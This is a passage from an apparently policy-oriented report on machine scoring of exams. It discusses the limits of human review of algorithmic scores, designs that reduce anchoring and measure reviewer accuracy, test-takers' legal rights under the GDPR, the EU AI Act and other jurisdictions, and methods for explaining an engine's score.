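The same problem arises wherever officials supervise algorithms. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machine, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Legal rights can depend on how that word is interpreted.

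Green's first objection is that most evidence suggests people cannot provide the oversight these policies require. They follow bad recommendations and override good ones. Police in London judged matches from a facial recognition system to be correct at three times the true rate. American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial. Being able to overrule the system also let judges add their own biases, and they often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

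The second objection is that a promise of human oversight makes a faulty system look safe and shifts the blame to the people overseeing it when it fails. Detroit police wrongly arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "a horrible investigation", and the technology companies blamed the operators. Green holds the chief and the companies more responsible than the people they blamed, because they chose to put an unreliable system into use. A testing body could likewise shift blame if it gave reviewers a minute per essay and then held them responsible for the scoring engine's mistakes.

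Green argues that before a government agency uses an algorithm, it should have to justify that use in writing, show evidence that the planned human oversight works, and win public approval. Green does not conclude that governments should leave decisions to machines. Under Green's rule, an exam board would have to show how many wrong scores its reviewers correct before it could offer human review as a safeguard.

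The evidence may be less one-sided than this suggests. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) describes the research results as mixed and looks for the conditions that make oversight effective. One success comes from American child welfare, where workers use a risk score to help decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) reports that they were less likely to follow the score when a technical glitch had made it wrong. They could still check it against the correct family history in their data system.

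Scoring also differs from many of Green's examples. A judge who reviews a risk score has to guess what a defendant will do, while an examiner has the whole essay and the rubric. Green argues that oversight is almost impossible because agencies adopt algorithms that predict better than people do, then ask people to catch their mistakes. But testing bodies often adopt engines to save time and money, and a trained examiner may well be a better judge of an unusual essay. Both differences are good reasons to expect more from examiners than from judges or police officers. Having all the evidence is clearly not enough, though, because the Greek teachers had it too.

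Green's critique concerns people who intervene in individual decisions as the algorithm makes them. People who score a random sample to measure an engine's error rate do useful work even if they never overrule a score, and the critique applies much less to them, provided they don't see the engine's scores first.

### Scoring before seeing the machine's score

The simplest remedy for anchoring is to have the reviewer commit to a score before seeing the machine's. In experiments outside scoring, asking people for a preliminary decision has reduced their reliance on bad advice. However, people prefer and trust designs that show them the recommendation immediately, as *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) notes, so reviewers' satisfaction is a bad test of whether a review system works.

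Williamson observes that parallel marking, in which the examiner and the engine score separately, avoids anchoring. This follows from the design and needs no experiment, but it doesn't establish whether the benefit lasts once the reviewer sees the machine's score and may revise their own.

*Human-AI Collaborative Essay Scoring* (2024) describes a study with this two-stage procedure. Ten trainee teachers and five experienced ones scored 50 English essays on one topic. They then saw an engine's scores, confidence and explanations, and could change their own scores. The study is closer to exam scoring than the work on police and judges. However, no comparison group saw the engine's scores from the start, so the study cannot show how much protection scoring first provides.

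A testing body that allows revisions should keep both the reviewer's original score and the revised one. If most revisions move toward the engine's score, it can have a third person score those essays without seeing any earlier scores. That would show whether the engine's scores are making reviewers more or less accurate.

The earlier scores still need to be hidden if another AI replaces the third person. In the experiment in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), a language model graded work from 0 to 5. In one condition, its prompt described the work as a revision and included a previous score, which the researchers had picked at random. The model's grades shifted toward that score.

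Having reviewers score an answer before they see the machine's score takes as long as ordinary scoring, so it suits the smaller sets of answers that people read anyway, such as a read-behind sample or disputed results. In a dispute, it also makes sense to hide that a machine gave the first score. Test-takers who ask for a review usually think their score is too low, and the Greek teachers corrected that kind of error less when they believed an AI had made it.

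### Planted errors and override rates

England's exam boards already plant answers with agreed marks to check how well their examiners mark. To check reviewers, a testing body could plant answers with deliberately wrong machine scores and count how many the reviewers correct. The Greek experiment did this once per teacher. A testing body would need many more cases, with scores that are too high and too low by varying amounts, and would have to keep the planted scores out of real results.

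If a reviewer corrects 30 of 50 planted errors, the estimate is 60 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be from 46 to 74 percent. With 1,000 planted errors across a team, the range for the team's average narrows to roughly 57 to 63 percent. Planted errors are therefore more useful for testing a review system than for ranking individual reviewers. They may also make the system look better than it is, because reviewers who keep seeing obvious mistakes could become more alert than they would be in normal work.

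Planting answers to test examiners is established practice in scoring, and it can reasonably be extended to reviewers. The practice doesn't show that reviewers become better at their job, but it gives a testing body the evidence that Green says should come before any reliance on human oversight.

It is much cheaper to monitor how often reviewers overrule the engine. A rate near zero is a warning that they may be approving everything, though it could also mean that the engine is very accurate. Some of the guidance Green examined treats a decision as solely automated if people agree with the machine too often. But a higher rate is not necessarily better:

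override rate = p × c + (1 − p) × s

As before, p is the engine's error rate, c is the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and s is the share of its correct scores that the reviewer changes to wrong ones. In this invented example, two reviewers each check 1,000 essays, 50 of which the engine scored wrongly.

| | Careful reviewer | Careless reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Scores changed | 50 | 50 |
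| Wrong scores corrected | 40 | 10 |
| Correct scores spoiled | 10 | 40 |
| Wrong scores at the end | 20 | 80 |

Both examiners overrule the engine on 5 percent of essays, but one removes more than half of the errors while the other leaves more errors than the engine made. A target for overrides could encourage the second kind of reviewing, because an examiner who falls short can meet it by overruling scores they agree with. Reviewing a mix of planted errors and answers whose machine scores are known to be right can distinguish the two examiners, because it measures c and s separately.

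The direction of the changes is also worth recording. If reviewers lower generous scores much more often than they raise harsh ones, they may be deferring to a strict engine, or the engine may be generous. A blind sample can show which explanation is correct.

### Time, authority and reasons

A reviewer needs enough time to read the answer and the power to change its score, but neither guarantees good review. Green notes that officials in most high-stakes settings can already overrule the algorithm and tend to do it badly. The Greek teachers could enter any mark and did not face the time pressure of a live marking session.

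Reviewers with the authority to change a score may have incentives not to. Laux (2024), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, warns that overseers may lack competence or have harmful incentives. Paying reviewers by the essay would encourage them to agree with the machine, since agreeing is faster than disagreeing. Requiring them to explain changes but not approvals would have the same effect. Child welfare managers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, require written justification and a supervisor's approval for overrides. This might prevent careless changes, but it also makes agreeing easier than overriding. Under a fairer rule, reviewers would give a short reason tied to the text for every score they review, whether or not they change it.

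*AI-augmented judgement in teacher performance assessment* (Ersozlu, Ledger and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar approach, tried in Australia on portfolios that trainee teachers submit in their final year. An AI drafted feedback and had to cite evidence from the portfolio for each claim. Assessors checked the evidence, explained any disagreement and made the final decision. They worked faster and reported a lower workload. But only six assessors took part, and they marked different portfolios with and without the AI, so the researchers do not claim that the AI caused the improvement. Human review is a safeguard only if assessors notice wrong suggestions, and the reported gains in speed are not evidence that these assessors would have.

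Training is another common proposal, and research on automation bias outside scoring suggests that it reduces the problem somewhat but does not remove it. Monash Business School reported in August 2026 that the team behind the Greek experiment was developing a course on overseeing AI. *Does AI training increase teacher productivity?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026), a trial registered in February, includes grading tasks in which the AI's suggestions vary in strictness. Another trial, *Teacher Biases and AI* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali, 2026), is examining how an AI tool interacts with teachers' judgement and biases when they grade. Neither trial appears to have published results.

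The trial most relevant to the design of a review screen also has no public results yet. In *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2025) planned to have about 1,500 teachers grade several short pieces of student work. For each piece, the teacher would see no AI suggestion, a suggested grade, or the same grade with some context and a one-sentence rationale. Some of the suggestions would be wrong. The 2026 experiment had no condition without a suggestion, so this trial would give a better estimate of how much a suggested grade shifts teachers’ grades toward it.

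A rationale may not help. Green cites experiments in other fields in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, in one case even when the explanations were unrelated to how the algorithm worked. The result to look for is whether a rationale makes teachers accept fewer wrong suggestions. If it makes them accept every suggestion more often, it will seem to help whenever the AI is right.

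## What does the law entitle a test-taker to?

A test-taker who doubts a score may want to know whether a machine gave it, see the scored answer, get an explanation, or have a person score the answer again. European Union law covers all four in unusual detail. The main law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed the use of personal data in the EU since May 2018. The EU's AI Act, in force since 2024, adds duties for organisations that build or use certain AI systems, but most of the duties that matter for scoring start only in December 2027.

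Some GDPR rights, such as the right to a copy of one's data, cover any personal data. Others apply only to solely automated decisions, which an organisation makes without meaningful human involvement, and only if they have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way. A result that decides graduation, a visa or a licence should easily be significant enough. Judging whether human involvement is meaningful is much harder, and most of a test-taker's rights over a machine score depend on that judgement.

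### Being told that a machine gives the score

Article 13 of the GDPR requires a testing body that makes solely automated decisions to tell candidates so when it collects their data, usually at registration. It must also give them meaningful information about the logic involved and the likely consequences. These duties do not apply if examiners take a meaningful part in every decision. The testing body must still tell candidates why it uses their data, but it has no specific duty to mention a scoring engine.

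The AI Act will fill much of this gap. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses a high-risk AI system to make decisions about people, or to help make them, must inform those people that it is doing so. This duty will apply even if an examiner makes the final decision, but it will not take effect before December 2027.

Since August 2, 2026, a narrower rule has required organisations to disclose that users are interacting with an AI system, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes. A candidate who talks to an automated interviewer in a speaking test should therefore learn that it is a machine. The rule does not help a candidate who talks to a human interviewer but whose recording an engine scores later.

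### Seeing the script and the comments

Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, failed the same open-book exam four times. After the accountancy institute rejected his challenge to the last result in 2010, Nowak asked for all the personal data it held about him. The institute sent 17 documents but withheld the exam script, arguing it contained no personal data. Ireland's data protection commissioner agreed and refused to investigate. The dispute reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose interpretations of EU law bind national courts.

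In *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017), the CJEU sided with Nowak and held that a candidate's exam answers are the candidate's personal data. The answers reveal what the candidate knows and how they think, the institute collects them to judge whether the candidate is fit for the profession, and the result can affect the candidate's career. The examiner's comments are also the candidate's personal data, even though they reveal something about the examiner too. Candidates can ask for both, whether or not the exam's own rules let them see their scripts, but they cannot demand the questions, which are not about them. The case arose under an older directive, but the GDPR defines personal data in essentially the same way.

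A machine's score is an assessment of the candidate, just as an examiner's comment is. The same reasoning should therefore cover the score and other data the engine stores about an essay, such as a predicted score of 3.48 before rounding, a confidence value or the code that sent the essay to a human scorer. The CJEU has not ruled on scoring engines, but in a later case about credit scores it confirmed that people can ask for a profile a company has generated about them.

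The right to have inaccurate data corrected is less useful to someone who wants a better score. Exam answers are meant to show what the candidate knew on the day, so a wrong answer is an accurate record of a gap in knowledge. The CJEU accepted that candidates could demand a correction if, for example, the institute mixed up two scripts, lost some of the pages or recorded comments that did not match the examiner's assessment.

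These examples suggest that candidates have good grounds to demand a correction when transcription software gets their answers wrong. If a speech recogniser turns "fifteen" into "fifty", the transcript misstates the answer much as a lost page would, and the testing body would then find it hard to defend a score based on the wrong words. If the transcript is right but the scoring engine gives the argument too low a score, the candidate is disputing an assessment, and the right to correction probably does not apply.

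EU countries may restrict these rights by law if they have a good enough reason. Irish law at the time treated an early request about exam results as if the candidate had made it on the day the results came out, so nobody could use data protection law to get a result early. A candidate who waits too long may find that the script has been destroyed, because the CJEU saw no obvious reason to keep identifiable scripts once the result is final and nobody can challenge it.

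### Having the score explained

Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a solely automated decision. Lawyers disagreed for years about how much this required. The CJEU ruled on the question in February 2025, in a case about a mobile phone contract.

An Austrian phone company had refused a customer the contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her credit as too poor. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. It also sent her a score, which indicated very good credit and so made the refusal even harder to understand. An expert appointed by an Austrian court thought the company should hand over much more:

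- the personal data it had used for each factor
- the mathematical formula
- the value it had assigned to her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data received the same value

The expert also wanted a list of scores that the company had calculated by the same rule over a year, so she could check the explanation.

The CJEU held that people have a genuine right to an explanation of how the automated process works and of the result it reached in their case. They must be able to understand the explanation, because its purpose is to let them contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. However complicated its system is, an organisation must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" concisely and in plain language. The CJEU's press release on the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), gives one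 possible method, telling people how far different data would have changed the result.

A testing body could not meet this standard by sending the candidate a regression with 1,500 terms. It also could not say that the engine had applied the rubric if the engine had predicted scores from patterns in earlier essays, because that would not describe the procedure it used. The ruling does not resolve the technical problem of how to explain a neural network's score accurately in a few sentences.

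Under the ruling, a testing body cannot refuse to give an explanation just because the company that sells the scoring engine objects that it would reveal trade secrets. It has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the candidate can see. Austria had a law that generally denied access where it would endanger a trade secret, and the CJEU held that EU law does not allow such a blanket exclusion.

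A testing body might have a better reason to withhold details, because coaching companies could use them to teach candidates how to fool the scoring engine. The judgment does not discuss this problem. The GDPR allows countries to restrict access in order to protect important public interests, which could plausibly include the integrity of a national exam. But a country would have to pass a law to do this, and the restriction would have to be necessary and proportionate.

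### Having a person look again

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision with significant effects. In SCHUFA, a judgment on credit scoring, the CJEU (2023) read this as a ban that applies even if nobody objects. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents.

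None of these exceptions fits a high-stakes test perfectly. A private language test involves a contract, but a candidate could argue that automated scoring is not necessary for that contract, since an examiner could score the answer. In November 2025, the Commission proposed changing Article 22 so that an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. Consent is a weak basis for a test that students must take to graduate, because they cannot freely refuse. A public exam board that wants to rely on a scoring engine alone would therefore be safest if a law authorised this.

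Whichever exception applies, candidates must be able to get a person to intervene, give their own view and contest the decision. The GDPR normally requires organisations to respond within a month and free of charge. It does not specify how the person should review a score, and Article 22 does not expressly require a blind second reading. A month can also be too long for a student whose university place depends on the result.

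The SCHUFA case was about who makes the decision when one organisation calculates a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA, a German company, gives banks scores that predict whether people will repay their loans. A woman who had been refused a loan asked how SCHUFA had calculated her score. The company described its methods in broad terms but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and the banks made the decisions.

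The CJEU rejected this argument because banks almost always refused a loan when the applicant had a poor score. When a bank "draws strongly" on a score, calculating that score is already an automated decision. Otherwise, applicants could be left without an explanation, since SCHUFA would not have to explain a decision it did not make, and the bank could not explain a score without knowing how SCHUFA had calculated it.

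Tests often involve the same division of work. A testing company might use an engine to score an essay and send the result to a university, which rejects everyone below a fixed score. If the SCHUFA reasoning applies to tests, the company makes a decision under Article 22 when it issues the score, even if a person at the university signs the rejection letter. The candidate can then demand an explanation and a human review from the company. This extension of the ruling seems sensible, although an exam score measures present ability and a credit score predicts future behaviour. It would be less convincing if the university treated the test as one of many factors in an application.

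The ruling may also help test-takers when human examiners score only part of a test. Suppose a visa requires 65 points in each of four skills. Examiners give a candidate at least 70 in three of them, and an engine alone gives 64 for speaking. The engine's score decided the outcome even though examiners scored most of the test, so the speaking score should count as a solely automated decision.

### How adding a reviewer can remove the rights

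These rules give testing bodies an incentive to add a cursory human check before releasing results. In a hypothetical example, an engine alone scores a test that 20,000 candidates fail, and each can request a human review. If 1,000 do so and a careful reading takes six minutes, the reviews take 100 hours. The testing body could instead pay someone to approve all 20,000 failing results before release, which would take about 56 hours at ten seconds each. If those approvals counted as meaningful human involvement, the results would no longer be solely automated, and the 1,000 candidates would lose their Article 22 rights to an explanation and a human review, even though nobody had read their essays.

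Under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, human review must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and has to consider all the relevant data. Approving a score in ten seconds would clearly not meet this standard.

It is harder to decide whether a review is meaningful when the reviewer spends two minutes on each essay and occasionally changes a score. Such a review might well qualify even if it corrects few errors. The Greek teachers had the necessary competence, authority and information, yet they left much of the error in place. A legal test based on a reviewer's powers and information does not measure whether the reviewer catches mistakes. A candidate whose score is still wrong after such a review has no right under Article 22 to another review.

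Candidates will also struggle to prove that a review was nominal. They would need to know how long the reviewer spent on the essay, what was on the screen and how often reviewers change scores, and the testing body holds this information. If it maintains that a person made the decision, it can refuse to explain the automated process, which makes its claim harder to challenge. Candidates can complain to a data protection authority, which can investigate, and the testing body must be able to demonstrate that it complies with the GDPR. But this may take far longer than a university will keep a place open.

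If employees approve almost every score the engine produces, they arguably "draw strongly" on it, as the banks did in SCHUFA. A court could then treat the engine's score as the real decision, despite the approval. The argument may fail, because the CJEU was concerned with a gap between separate organisations, while here the engine and the reviewer belong to the same testing body. A high approval rate also does not clearly show that employees draw strongly on the engine's scores.

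Checking whether reviewers correct planted errors would give an authority better evidence than job descriptions and screenshots. If reviewers corrected most of them, the testing body could reasonably claim that their involvement was meaningful. No EU rule expressly requires this check.

A testing body can avoid much of this uncertainty by offering every candidate a human review and an explanation, whether a person or a machine gave the first score. The GDPR allows organisations to do more than the minimum it sets.

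### When is a scoring engine high-risk?

Adding a reviewer has no such effect under the AI Act. Most of the Act's duties apply to high-risk systems, and its Annex III lists the uses that normally make a system high-risk, including evaluating learning outcomes in educational and vocational training institutions. In May 2026, the European Commission explained how it interprets these rules in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The guidelines will not bind the courts even in their final version, which the Commission planned to adopt by the end of 2026, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026).

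Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), a system's intended purpose determines whether it is high-risk. An engine intended to score exams keeps that purpose however many people check its work, so the provider (the company that develops the system) cannot make it low-risk simply by requiring human involvement.

The Commission distinguishes between assessments that lead to a grade or qualification and those that only help students learn. An engine that scores a final exam or coursework counting towards the final grade is high-risk, but a program that comments on practice essays is not. A study aid can become high-risk, however, if teachers use its reports to decide grades.

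It is less clear whether Annex III covers tests outside schools and universities. The Commission interprets "educational and vocational training institutions" broadly, including private institutions, adult education and non-formal courses that lead to a certificate. But companies that only sell language tests for visas, and some bodies that license professionals, do not teach. Their tests can matter as much as a school exam, and the Commission's interpretation might cover them, but its draft leaves this unclear. Someone who takes a language test for a visa may therefore have weaker protection under the Act than a student who takes a similar test at a college.

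General models such as GPT raise a different problem because their developers sell them for almost any purpose. Under the draft guidelines, a developer whose marketing promotes high-risk uses cannot rely on a ban on those uses in the small print. If an exam board takes a general model that is not classified as high-risk and adapts it to score exams, the board can become the provider and take on the provider's duties. An exam board that writes a scoring prompt may therefore have much more paperwork than one that buys a finished scoring engine.

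### Exceptions for tools that check human scoring

Article 6(3) exempts some systems that would otherwise be high-risk. The exemption can apply if a system performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of completed human work, detects patterns or deviations in earlier human decisions, or does preparatory work for an assessment. The provider decides whether its own product qualifies, under the supervision of national authorities.

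The European Commission's web page *Education and vocational training* gives examples of exempt tools. One monitors how teachers grade over time. If a teacher who usually gives high grades for an assignment suddenly gives low grades for similar work, the tool flags the change, and a person investigates and may adjust the grades. Another calculates a weighted average of grades a student has already received.

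Engines that give every essay a second score are harder to classify. Suppose an examiner gives an essay a 2, the engine gives it a 4, and the essay goes to a senior examiner because the scores differ. The engine is checking human work, a kind of use Ofqual favours in England, but it does so by evaluating the student's essay, not by looking for a pattern in the examiner's decisions. The Commission wants providers to read the exceptions narrowly and does not regard scoring as a narrow procedural task, but it exempts tools that flag errors in finished human work. An engine that reports an unmarked page would probably qualify for that exemption, but one that independently scores the whole essay might not.

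Another rule makes an exemption for second-score engines even less likely. A system that performs profiling is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the exceptions. Profiling means the automated use of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person. Scoring seems to fit this definition, because exam answers are personal data and the engine uses them to evaluate the candidate's ability. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026), an article by a law firm, also warns that the exceptions may be narrower than many providers expect.

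A provider also would not avoid the high-risk classification by splitting a system into parts. It might sell one program that calculates an essay's score, another that estimates confidence in that score and a third that sends essays with doubtful scores to people. If their combined output influences the result, the Commission would treat them as a single high-risk system.

These narrow exceptions may discourage testing bodies from using an engine to check examiners, because the duties that would apply are heavy, and candidates would then lose any benefit from the checks. However, a checking engine can also influence results through anchoring without candidates ever learning about it.

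### Human oversight and explanation under the AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. The deployer, the organisation using the system, must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act's explicit mention of automation bias improves on rules that only require a human reviewer. But Article 14 does not require a person to read every essay, nor does it give candidates the right to a second reading.

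Article 86 gives candidates their own right to an explanation. It applies when a deployer makes a decision based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, and the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. If asked, the deployer must explain what role the AI system played and the main elements of the decision. *EU AI Act Article 86*, by agentliability-eu, points out that the right covers decisions with a human in the loop.

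Under Article 86, test-takers therefore have a right to an explanation even if the testing body adds a human reviewer, though adding one may still remove their right to a human review under the GDPR. The testing body would have to explain how the engine's score influenced the person who approved it, which might reveal that the reviewer approves every score. Article 86 adds nothing where the GDPR already gives a right to such an explanation.

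### Did Article 86 move to December 2027?

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026. Shortly before that date, the EU postponed them through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The main reasons it gave were delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up the national bodies that check compliance.

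On the wording of the new Article 113, Article 86 has applied since August 2, 2026. Article 113 postpones Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III to December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III. These sections cover classification, human oversight, the information that providers must give deployers, and the duty to tell people about the system. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the new regulation's list of amendments goes from Article 77 to Article 95 without mentioning it. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the changes, lists eleven changes, none to Article 86. The Act's general starting date also stayed the same, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* shows.

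A candidate probably cannot use Article 86 yet, because it covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that makes the systems in Annex III high-risk does not apply until December 2027. A candidate could argue that they need not wait for that rule because Annex III already names the relevant systems.

A bigger obstacle is the new Article 111(2), which covers high-risk systems already in use before the postponed rules start. The Act applies to operators of these systems only if the systems' designs change significantly on or after that date. "Operators" includes deployers, the organisations that owe the explanation. Read literally, this exempts every scoring engine in use today from Article 86, at least until December 2027.

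A court might interpret the exemption more narrowly, because it seems meant to spare companies from rebuilding existing products, which giving an explanation does not require. But the literal reading is strong, so a testing body that refused an explanation under Article 86 in December 2026 would have a good defence. For now, candidates are better off relying on the GDPR if the decision was solely automated.

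For some engines, the wait could be much longer:

| Scoring engine | When would the AI Act's high-risk duties apply? |
|---|---|
| New engine, first used in January 2028 | Immediately |
| Engine for a public exam authority, first used in 2026 | By August 2, 2030 |
| Engine for a private testing company, first used in 2026 and never significantly changed | Possibly never |
| The same private engine, significantly redesigned in 2028 | From the redesign |

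It is unclear which changes count as significant. Testing bodies often retrain engines for new questions, and providers update the language models that some engines depend on. If routine retraining does not count, a private company has a reason to launch its engine before December 2027 and to avoid calling later changes a redesign.

### The United Kingdom, Brazil, China and the United States

Other legal systems combine the same rights in different ways.

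| | See the answer and comments | Explanation of a machine score | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU (GDPR) | Yes, with possible national limits | Yes, if solely automated | Yes, if solely automated |
| UK | Comments and marks, but not the candidate's answers | Yes, if solely automated | Yes, if solely automated |
| Brazil | General right of access to personal data | Criteria and procedures, if solely automated | Review, but not necessarily by a person |
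| China | General right to view and copy personal data | Yes, if the decision has a major impact | Right to refuse a solely automated decision |
| United States | Records held by schools and state education agencies | No general right | No general right |

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since amended it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. Organisations can now make most solely automated decisions without relying on one of the EU's three exceptions. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as information about health. After a significant automated decision, the organisation must tell those affected and let them comment, contest it and get a person to intervene.

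The UK Act also defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", so the problem of nominal reviewers remains. Ministers can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful, which could settle hard cases or allow forms of review that do little for candidates. UK courts may consider the SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet rulings but need not follow them.

UK law gives candidates a weaker right to see their exam scripts than the EU's default position after Nowak. The Data Protection Act 2018 exempts the information that candidates record during an exam from the right of access, though they can still ask for their marks and the examiner's comments. Many exam boards provide scripts anyway under their own rules. If a candidate asks for marks before the results come out, the exam board can wait until 40 days after publication or five months after the request, whichever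 is earlier.

Article 20 of Brazil's general data protection law, the LGPD, gives people the right to request a review of solely automated decisions that affect their interests, and to ask for clear information about the criteria and procedures used. If an organisation withholds this information as a trade secret, the data protection authority can audit the system for discrimination. The original 2018 text promised a review by a natural person, but the government removed those words before the law took effect. In 2019, the president vetoed Congress's attempt to restore a version of them. A testing body could therefore argue that rescoring an essay with a second engine satisfies Article 20, even though that engine might repeat the first one's error.

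A bill on AI could restore human review in Brazil. The Senate passed it in December 2024, and it is still pending in the Chamber of Deputies. The Senate's version would give people affected by high-risk systems the right to an explanation and a human review. High-risk uses include assessments that determine a student's progress.

Article 24 of China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since 2021, gives people two separate rights when an automated decision has a major impact on their rights and interests. They can request an explanation, and they can refuse to let an organisation make the decision solely by automated means. The word "solely" appears only in the right to refuse, so the right to an explanation may still apply when a human reviews the decision, as it does under Article 86 of the AI Act. However, the law defines automated decision-making through examples such as analysing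 a person's behaviour, interests, finances or health, and it is debatable whether scoring an essay fits that definition.

US law gives test-takers no general right to an explanation or a human review of a machine score. Under the federal Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act of 1974 (FERPA), parents can inspect their child's education records, and students take over this right when they turn 18 or enter college. Schools and state education agencies have 45 days to respond. Families can also ask them to correct inaccurate or misleading records. As in Nowak, this helps when a school has recorded the wrong grade, but not when a family thinks the work deserved a better one. FERPA generally does not cover a private company that runs an admissions or licensing test on its own account.

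New York went further in 1979 with a "truth in testing" law for college and graduate admissions tests. Test-takers can get the questions, their own answers and the correct answers for certain sittings. This lets them check a multiple-choice score almost completely, but helps much less with an essay score.

Some newer state privacy laws cover automated decisions about education, but they generally exempt public agencies, including those that run state tests. American students and school districts therefore depend mostly on each testing programme's rules, or on other legal arguments, such as the failed challenge to the test's validity in Texas.

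## What can an explanation of a score contain?

EU law requires explanations that people can understand but leaves their form largely open. A candidate may want to know four things, and each requires an explanation to include different material.

| What the candidate wants to know | Material that can answer it |
|---|---|
| How does the testing body score this test in general? | The rubric, sample answers, and a description of the engine and the human checks |
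| Why did my answer get this score? | The features or passages that moved the score, and by how much |
| What would have earned more? | Changes that raise the score when the engine scores the answer again |
| Is the score sound enough to contest? | The text the engine received, the score before rounding, the engine's confidence, and its record of agreement with examiners |

General information is the easiest to provide, because one document serves everyone. Duolingo's *Scoring Guide for Teachers, 2026* (2026), for example, covers the overall score, the subscores, the question types and the use of AI in scoring the company's English test. A guide like this helps people prepare, but it cannot explain why one candidate's essay got a lower score than another's.

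A candidate deciding whether to contest a score needs facts about their own answer. For example, a predicted score just below a rounding boundary is a good reason to ask for a review. The text the engine received can matter even more, because it may be missing part of the answer. Ofqual's rules require marking to take account of all the admissible evidence. Williamson points out that nobody could tell, without further investigation, whether an opaque engine had ignored the second half of an answer.

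### Criteria, weights and sample answers

The simplest explanation of a total score is a score for each criterion, such as 4 for organization and 2 for grammar. This explanation is reliable if the engine calculates the criterion scores separately and then combines them, but the labels can be misleading if a single language model produces all the scores.

*Inside the Scorer* (Huang, Wang and Hsieh, 2026) looked for separate criteria inside 25 small language models. The researchers took good answers from an English test for college students in Taiwan and had another model damage them on one criterion at a time, for example by adding grammar mistakes. They compared each scoring model's internal activity on the original and damaged answers to find a "direction" for each of six criteria, including grammar. They then pushed the activity in one of these directions while the model scored a damaged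 answer.

If a model judged grammar separately, a grammar push should help an answer with damaged grammar much more than a vocabulary push would. On average, a push that matched the damaged trait helped only 0.007 points more than one that didn't, a difference of about 2 percent of the matching push's effect. Pushing along the spelling and punctuation direction affected scores the most overall.

These models had not been trained to score or to follow instructions, and their scores agreed only modestly with those of human scorers, so the result may not hold for engines in real use. Human scorers also let their overall impression affect their scores on individual criteria, and the models may have reproduced this pattern. Even so, a testing body should check that its criterion scores are separate before presenting them that way. Huang and colleagues describe how Duolingo's test avoids the problem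 by dividing writing ability into components and letting a language model's rating affect the total only through its own component.

An engine with hand-designed features allows an exact breakdown. Take the invented formula again:

score = 0.6 + 0.004 × words + 0.5 × vocabulary level − 0.1 × errors per 100 words

The 400-word essay with a vocabulary level of 3 and five errors per 100 words scored 3.2. If the average essay has 350 words, a vocabulary level of 2.5 and six errors per 100 words, it would score 2.65. Relative to that average, this essay gained 0.2 points for length, 0.25 for vocabulary and 0.1 for accuracy. These gains add up to the full difference of 0.55, but the breakdown does not justify giving points for length.

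Sample answers let candidates compare their essay with essays that examiners agreed deserved a 2, a 3 or a 4, much as scorers do in training. They reveal nothing about the engine, but a candidate whose essay got a 3 and seems clearly better than the sample 4 has a good reason to ask for a review. The comparison takes skill because two essays can differ in many ways, so candidates may need a teacher to make it for them.

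### Highlighted words and tests of faithfulness

A neural network has no short formula to show a candidate, so developers often estimate which words or sentences influenced the score and highlight them. These techniques are called saliency methods. A common one, SHAP, uses a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players.

Suppose an essay has only two sentences, A and B. The engine predicts a score of 1.0 with neither, 2.0 with A alone, 1.4 with B alone and 3.0 with both. Adding A first raises the score by 1.0, and adding it after B raises it by 1.6, so A gets the average, 1.3. By the same method, B gets 0.7. The two values add up to the full rise of 2.0 points. An essay of 20 sentences has more than a million possible combinations, so the software normally estimates these values from a sample of them.

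Highlighting shows which parts of an essay influenced the score but not why. The engine might give credit for "however" because it links two ideas well, or only because the word was common in high-scoring training essays. The estimate of influence can also be wrong. Williamson cites Lottridge and colleagues, who judged in 2024 that saliency values could not yet explain AI-generated marks satisfactorily.

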